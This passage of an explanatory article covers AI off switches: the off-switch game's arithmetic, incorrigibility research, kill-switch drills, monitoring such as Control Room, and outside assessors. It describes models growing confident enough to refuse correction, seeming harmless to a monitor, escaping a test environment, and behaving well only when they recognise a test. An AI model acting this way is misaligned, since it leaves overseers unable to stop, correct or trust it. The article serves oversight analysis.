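| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring, person never errs | Deferring, person errs 10% of the time | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 6 | 5.1 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 9 | 8.0 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 0.8% |
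| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

At a probability of 0.6, the person is still worth asking even if they are wrong a third of the time. At 0.99, they would have to be right more than 99 times in 100, which would be hard for a tired engineer answering an alert at night.

Acting at once is the right choice in the lower rows if the machine's probabilities are correct, but they may be wrong. Suppose a design error leads the machine to put the probability at 0.99 when it is really 0.6, and the person errs 10 percent of the time. The machine calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 8.9, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth 2.8 and deferring 5.1. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Ryan Carey, 2018) made this kind of objection, showing that mistakes in a machine's starting beliefs or programmed goals can remove its reason to obey. People most need an off switch when the designers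 have made such a mistake.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has raised a related problem. As a machine learns what people want, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to defer to them. This may do little harm if it has learned correctly, but if it is confident in the wrong answer, it will have no reason to accept correction.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong tried to make a machine indifferent to its off switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) proved that some learning methods don't teach a system to avoid interruptions, and that designers can modify others so that they don't either. The proof covers what a system learns from being interrupted, so it offers less reassurance about a model whose training data describes off switches and that can reason about its own.

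Developers don't train today's large models to solve the off-switch game, and nobody can read a probability such as 0.6 from their weights. The game is more useful as a warning against relying on a system's cooperation. Control Room avoids this reliance because its engine refuses requests regardless of the model's preferences. The alarm that triggers the refusal is more vulnerable, since a model with an incentive to stay on also has an incentive to appear harmless to the monitor.

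### Testing the stop

A drill can find faults like the September failure. A company could deliberately start a harmless job that breaks a rule, preferably at night and without warning the staff on duty, and record the times of the alert, the decision, the order and the last output. The drill would also show whether the staff knew they were allowed to stop the job. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system".

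OpenAI has run a similar test with a recording, replaying the agents' activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring. The monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than a day before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the monitoring after studying the same incident, and the recorded agents couldn't react to it. The replay also didn't test the halt, which failed in September even though the alarm worked.

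It takes many successful drills to show that a stop is reliable. A stop that fails one time in seven would still pass 20 independent drills in a row about 5 percent of the time. A company would need 59 drills without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the stop fails less than one time in 20, and 299 to be equally confident that it fails less than one time in 100. It could run an automatic check like Control Room's that many times in a day, but it could not run that many drills that wake people up, and the staff would start to expect them after the first few.

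Even 299 successful drills would be evidence only about the conditions they tested. A real system might misbehave during an outage, when the alerts go unread. It might also behave well during a drill because it recognizes the test. OpenAI's guidelines for training recommend tracking how often models do this and blocking progress if it happens too much, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also recommend alerts that automatically pause a run and page a person, and records that nobody can alter afterwards, so investigators can see what happened.

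Outsiders have reason to check all this, because a company that wants to keep its models running may be too easily satisfied with its own drills. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. Anthropic has since fixed some of them. According to CIOL, OpenAI has published no independent tests of Control Room and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how often the alarm was false.

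On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest training run, and Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for gaps, and Goodfire will study the inside of models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. None of the four is assigned to test the halt itself.

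Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that these terms don't give outsiders the same access as employees, which Sam Altman had promised.

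Assessors also lack an agreed standard. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. Each new model may have abilities nobody planned for, so its failures may be harder to anticipate than those of an aircraft wing, which inspectors roughly understand.

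Drills also cost little, so they can't show whether managers would stop a system when doing so was expensive. Stopping a test job at night costs almost nothing, and everyone knows it will be running again by morning. The airline could learn more by taking its chatbot offline for an hour on a busy Friday and sending the calls to its remaining telephone staff. Its managers would then know that the switch worked and that they were willing to use it for an hour, but not whether they would leave the chatbot off for a month.
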